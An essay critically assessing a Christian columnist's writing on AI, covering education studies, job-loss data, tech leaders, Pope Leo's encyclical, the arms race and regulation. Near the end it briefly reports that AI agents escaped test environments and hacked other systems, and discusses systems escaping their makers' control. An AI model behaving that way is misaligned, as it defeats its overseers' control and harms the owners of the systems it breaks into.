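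In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested something close to Moore's advice in a Turkish high school. They divided nearly a thousand students into three groups for math practice. One group had only their books and notes, another had an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, and a third had a version that gave hints written with teachers and withheld the answers. All the students then took an exam without help.

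| Group | Practice score compared with books and notes | Exam score compared with books and notes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% higher | about the same |

Many students with the ordinary chatbot had asked it for the answer. This supports Moore's worry about people who hand over their thinking. It also supports his refusal to ban the technology, because the students who got hints still had to work and did no worse on the exam, although they did no better either, despite excellent practice scores. The students with the ordinary chatbot did not notice that they had learned less, which is a difficulty for Moore because he relies on people to observe themselves and correct the habit.

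The experiment covered only teenagers learning math over a few sessions. The students' mistake seems easy to make when reading the Bible too, though no exam measures what a reader of Romans loses by looking up the answer too soon.

### The end of the lifelong career

Six months earlier, Moore had joked that his readers no longer needed to seek God's will for their careers. *Your Understanding of Calling Is About to Change Radically* (Moore, 2026) responds to "Something Big Is Happening", an essay by Matt Shumer, who works in the AI industry. Shumer's essay had reached 60 million views on X within days. Shumer compared the moment to February 2020, when few people were paying attention to a virus in China, and predicted mass job losses among office workers.

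Moore then turns to what he considers undisputed, citing Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Amodei told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. But some people in the industry dispute this forecast. Newport reports in *The Pope vs. Silicon Valley* that Altman has admitted he was "pretty wrong" to predict that AI would automate large numbers of jobs, and that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called it "lazy" for executives to blame layoffs on AI. Newport suspects that both men are mostly protecting the industry's image.

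Moore himself predicts that the old pattern of choosing a career and spending a life in it is about to end, and he says this will hold whoever is right. Moore's father, who worked for the FBI and the Ford Motor Company, had a more varied career than many of his peers. Moore thinks a surgeon in 2046 may need skills that a surgeon today would not recognize. This example doesn't show that the old pattern will end, because the surgeon would still have spent her life in one career. For that pattern to end, whole occupations would have to disappear, which Moore also expects but doesn't argue for.

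Moore then says he wants Christians to see calling as a life of serving others with whatever gifts they have. They have treated it as a definite job that God wants them to find, usually at about 18. A programmer whose job disappears still has the attention and discipline it required, and may use them for something he never imagined. Moore says all his own years of writing and preaching may have been preparation for a month in a nursing home, when a roommate who is afraid to die will need Moore to tell him that Jesus loves him. If so, he says, those years would have been worth it.

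### Losing an income

Moore's distinction between what a person is for and what an employer paid him to do could help someone who has lost a job and feels worthless. Moore says he won't wave away the dangers, but he has no advice about rent, debt or health insurance, and he doesn't ask what a church owes to members who can't find work. He writes that the world will still need wisdom, integrity, creativity and care. Care is already needed a great deal, yet most of the people who provide it are badly paid. Abraham, his model for going out without knowing where, had servants and a good deal of property when he left home.

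The jobs data from late 2026 are worrying but fall well short of Amodei's forecast. Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) covered a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if its pre-pandemic trend had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers name AI as a possible cause. It can't be the whole cause, since in April 2023 GPT-4 was a month old and few companies had put it to use. Amodei's five-year forecast runs until 2030, so it is too early to say he was wrong.

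The same researchers say the gap comes from companies hiring fewer people, rather than from layoffs. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen had found a similar pattern in payroll records. Among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment had fallen 13% relative to less exposed work, while employment among older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown.

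Moore wrote mainly for people with a career behind them. He tells the programmer that he will keep the habits he formed at work, but a 23-year-old whom nobody hires has not had the chance to form them. Even in a first job, she may not form them easily if she leaves the work to AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), a study from Amodei's company, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 mostly junior software engineers learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterward, compared with 67% for those without one. The engineers who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who let it write the code.

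## Moore on the companies that build AI, its dangers and who could restrain it

In *Tech Broligarchs Want Jesus Out of the Way* (5 February 2025), a year before his column on careers, Moore attacked the people who run the big technology companies, whom he calls "tech bros". Elon Musk was then cutting federal spending for President Trump, and Moore complained that Musk and a few employees in their twenties could in effect veto what Congress had decided. Moore had expected technology to cause a constitutional crisis indirectly, through social media and the polarization it feeds. He thought it had now caused one directly, and he asked whether the reason was partly theological.

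### People as data

Moore takes his answer from *Superbloom*, a book by the technology writer Nicholas Carr. Carr points out that Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Meta, used to call his social network a "graph", a term from the mathematics of networks. Carr concludes that Zuckerberg has "a mechanistic view of society" as a technological system built like the internet.

Moore says that nearly everyone who builds social media, AI and virtual reality shares this view, and that they apply it to individual people too. He argues that if only measurable things count, nobody will respect a human nature that can't be measured. He also argues that people who regard every limit as arbitrary and "analog" have no reason to let laws or constitutions stop them. He uses this reasoning to connect Zuckerberg's graph to Musk's conduct in Washington.

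The charge fits Musk best, since he has said that humans must merge with machines and are most likely living in a simulation. Moore also quotes Sam Altman, who said that powerful AI would require changes to the social contract, but a person can believe that without thinking people are machines. Bryan Johnson, an entrepreneur who claims he can engineer his body to escape death, doesn't run an AI company. These examples don't come close to showing that the view is "almost unanimous".

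Moore's step from a mechanical view of people to lawlessness is also doubtful. He says the digital view of humanity can't fit with the vision of James Madison, but Madison thought about government in rather mechanical terms. He wanted a constitution in which one official's ambition would check another's, so that it would work even if the officials weren't virtuous. Moore's own examples of overreach include "a million different Nimrods", after the ancient king whom Genesis connects with Babel. Nimrod had no digital view of humanity, and rulers who accept no limits are dangerous whatever they think a person is.

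Moore argues that technology leaders can accept an abstract God, such as Spinoza's, who never judges anyone. He finds Jesus harder to dismiss because Jesus is a particular person who said particular things. None of the leaders Moore quotes mentions Jesus, so the title is Moore's inference about where their beliefs lead.

Moore also blames the public. He writes that the tech bros have inherited the earth for now, and that this is the public's doing: "That's not their fault. It's ours." His reason is that people believed it when they were told they were only data and appetites.

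He blamed the public again in *Trump’s AI Jesus Might Be the Messiah We’ve Been Looking For* (2026), after the president posted and then deleted an AI-generated image of himself as Jesus. (Trump said it showed him as a doctor.) Moore thinks the image exposed the president's expectation that Christians will support him whatever he does. He says almost nothing about the software, and he isn't worried that the picture fooled anyone. He quotes a 2016 Guardian editorial, which warned that market-driven religion produces "a market-driven approach to truth". An image generator, which makes whatever picture its user asks for, would have illustrated this well, but Moore doesn't make the connection.

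### Pope Leo and the machinelike human being

Moore found an ally in Pope Leo XIV. Leo signed his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), on 15 May 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes this papal letter as addressed to people inside and outside the Catholic Church. Leo calls AI a valuable tool but warns that it won't benefit everyone if only a few powerful people build and control it, according to New Lines Magazine's *The Surprising Reach of Pope Leo’s New Doctrine on AI* (2026).

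In *All Christians Should Listen to Pope Leo on AI* (27 May 2026), Moore agrees with the pope that AI becoming too humanlike is less of a danger than people becoming more like machines. Leo blames a "technocratic paradigm" that values efficiency, control and power above human dignity and reduces people to their functions. As his own evidence, Moore points to solitary vices, which he calls cold and machinelike and thinks have replaced sociable ones.

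These are separate complaints. A warehouse that times its workers to the second treats them like machines, but the workers may stay as human as ever and resent it. A man who bets alone on his phone has changed his own habits, but he is hardly acting like a machine, since machines don't crave anything. The claim makes the most sense if the first problem leads to the second, and people who are constantly measured by employers and apps start to judge themselves by the same numbers. Moore said something like this in 2025, when he blamed people for believing what the tech bros told them about themselves.

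Moore answers the technocratic view with the opening of John's Gospel, where the Word is with God, is God and becomes flesh. He takes this to mean that communion, personality and a body belong to the deepest reality, and that no algorithm can replace them. He also concedes that intelligence, decision-making and language are "necessary aspects" of the image of God, though the image can't be reduced to any of them. That is a change from the year before, when he argued that reason was not what set human beings apart. Calling language necessary also creates a difficulty about newborns, who have none.

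Doug Burgum, the US interior secretary, had objected that such statements were not part of a pope's role. Moore replies that he disagrees vigorously with Catholics about the papacy, but that the interior secretary is surely not a higher authority on what it means to be human. He concludes that the pope is right and the tech bros are wrong. But the two sides overlap a little, because Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, consulted on the encyclical and joined Leo at its presentation.

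### Babel and the bomb

Leo contrasts the Tower of Babel with Nehemiah's rebuilding of Jerusalem to show that technology can serve either domination or communion. Moore concentrates on Babel, which he says is "not so much about arrogance as about panic". In Genesis 11:4 the builders want to make a name for themselves and fear being scattered over the earth. Moore finds the same mixture of pride and fear in technology leaders who hope to live forever by uploading their brains, and who also build bunkers in case everything collapses.

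The verse supports the mixture better than it supports this preference for panic. The builders mention their name first, and they say nothing about death or weakness, two of the fears Moore attributes to them. But panic explains, as pride does not, why people keep building something they consider dangerous. Moore told Christianity Today in November 2025 that people in Silicon Valley often tell him that if they don't build AI, China will, and an engineer could believe that without being proud.

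Moore partly shares this fear. In the column on Leo, he writes that if Congress outlawed AI, it would be like "banning the bomb". Other countries would keep the weapon, and the United States and its allies would be at the mercy of China and Russia. He also says the world economy may depend on the AI industry. For these reasons, he considers some of Washington's deference to Silicon Valley prudent. But he expects the AI race to be far worse than nuclear proliferation, because nuclear weapons can't design other nuclear weapons.

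This is a good argument against a total ban by one country, which Moore calls the most extreme possibility, but a weak one against what the pope asked for. Merchant, Rennan and Nawaz report in *Pope Leo warns AI should be disarmed in manifesto on potential dangers* that Leo urged major regulation. He also wrote that caution may sometimes mean adopting AI more slowly, and that this is not the same as opposing progress. Moore's column warmly praises the encyclical but doesn't discuss either point.

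The history of nuclear weapons supports his conclusion less than he suggests. Governments never banned the bomb, but countries that feared each other agreed to limits without any of them having to disarm alone. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing it in the atmosphere, and Washington and Moscow later agreed to cut their arsenals. A similar agreement on AI would be harder to enforce, because anyone who steals a model can copy it, and inspectors can count missiles more easily than they can check what a data center is being used for.

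Moore's reading of Babel contains an argument for restraint. In Genesis, the builders could have done whatever they proposed, and Moore calls God's confusion of their language an act of mercy. If it was merciful to stop people who could have finished, a law that halts a dangerous project might be merciful too. God stopped everyone at once, whereas Congress can stop only Americans, which is a reason to seek an international agreement.

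Other Christians have used the same biblical ideas to ask for legislation. An article in The Washington Stand, a conservative Christian news site, appeals to the image of God and warns of a modern Babel. Its author wants Congress to require that humans make the decision wherever a mistake is irreversible, as in military targeting, nuclear command and health care triage. Most of these requirements would not help China. The exception may be on the battlefield, where an enemy that doesn't wait for a human decision could act faster.

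### Warnings from people he distrusts

According to the summary of *AI Tech Bros Seem Awful. They Might Be Telling Us the Truth* (16 September 2026), Moore writes that the heads of the most influential AI companies agree their systems are almost beyond human control, and asks, "Why does no one care?"

Many people tell pollsters they are concerned about AI. Conti (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse Is Already Here*, wrote that Americans' attitudes to AI mostly range from ambivalence to horror. But expressing horror in a poll is easy, and fewer people may be willing to do anything about it.

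The title raises the question of whether to believe a warning from someone you distrust. Bad character is mainly a reason for doubt when the speaker gains by being believed, so it matters whether company heads benefit from saying that their systems are nearly out of control. Moore's earlier columns support both answers. In the column on calling, he took Dario Amodei's forecast of job losses seriously partly because Amodei is hopeful about AI and runs a company that builds it. Three months later, Moore described how a warning can help the people who give it. He wrote that Silicon Valley names things everyone should rightly fear, then claims that the only alternative is to give limitless power to the smart people who build AI. A reader can believe the warning without accepting that claim.

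A day after Moore's September column, Tech Policy Press published a much more hostile account of the industry, Maréchal's *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* (2026). Maréchal argues that SpaceX's pitch to investors depends heavily on the claim that the industry will soon create an intelligence greater than any person's, or perhaps than all of humanity's. She calls this "typical Silicon Valley speculative hype", rooted in cult-like beliefs about uploading minds and replacing humanity with something better. She mostly criticizes the industry's promises, but she also objects when people treat it as settled that AI brings enormous changes, welcome or threatening, and that everyone can only adapt. By that reasoning, a chief executive who says his product is almost beyond control is also advertising its power.

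Moore agrees with much of this, including the complaint about uploading. But Maréchal's reasons why company heads might exaggerate are not evidence that they have. An executive with absurd beliefs about immortality could still be right about what his engineers have built. She considers these leaders dangerous because of their power, and they would be more dangerous if their systems were as capable as they say.

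People who dismiss the warnings can have interests too. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, says industry insiders and political groups are trying to keep AI unregulated by spreading the idea that concern about AI safety is a paid influence campaign. He concedes that well-funded groups also promote the warnings. His criticism doesn't apply to Maréchal, who wants to push back against the companies, but it shows that asking who profits won't settle the question.

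Frightening people may not be good advertising, because the same claim could attract an investor and alarm everyone else. Newport doubts that technology leaders realize how much anxiety they have spread.

If the company heads are right, the claim Moore endorsed in May leaves out a danger. A system could escape its makers' control even if it isn't humanlike and its users haven't become machinelike. This third danger could easily be the worst of the three.

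### Whether anyone can slow AI down

Moore counts himself among "those of us in the middle", between the doomers and the boosters. His politics fit that description, since he opposes a ban but distrusts the companies. But he also foresees an arms race far worse than the nuclear one, which is not a very moderate view of the danger.

In the November 2025 interview, Christianity Today asked Moore about Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who had written that companies may need to slow down until someone invents better safety methods. He answered that there is "no mechanism to slow down technological development" when the companies are large and multinational, and that any single country would struggle to control it. He advised Christians to cultivate slowness in their own lives instead.

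Governments have gained more power since then. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported that month. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents since January 2026, and New York will do so from January 2027, according to The Paypers (2026). None of these laws limits how fast a company may develop AI, so Moore is still right that neither Europe nor the United States has a speed limit. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals in Congress, none of them law. One, a draft called the SAFE AI Act, would let the government require such limits.

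With such laws, it would also matter less whether anyone trusts the tech bros. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December 2026 that the Commission was planning formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI. Both had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. An admission that exposes a company to a fine is easier to believe than a prediction that makes its product sound powerful. It is also much stronger evidence than Maréchal's charge of hype allows for.

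Moore's advice to live more slowly suits the danger he described in May. Praying without a phone may well help someone keep his attention and avoid thinking of himself as a set of numbers. But it doesn't make him any safer from a system that its makers can't control, and writing to his senator would be a better response to that danger.
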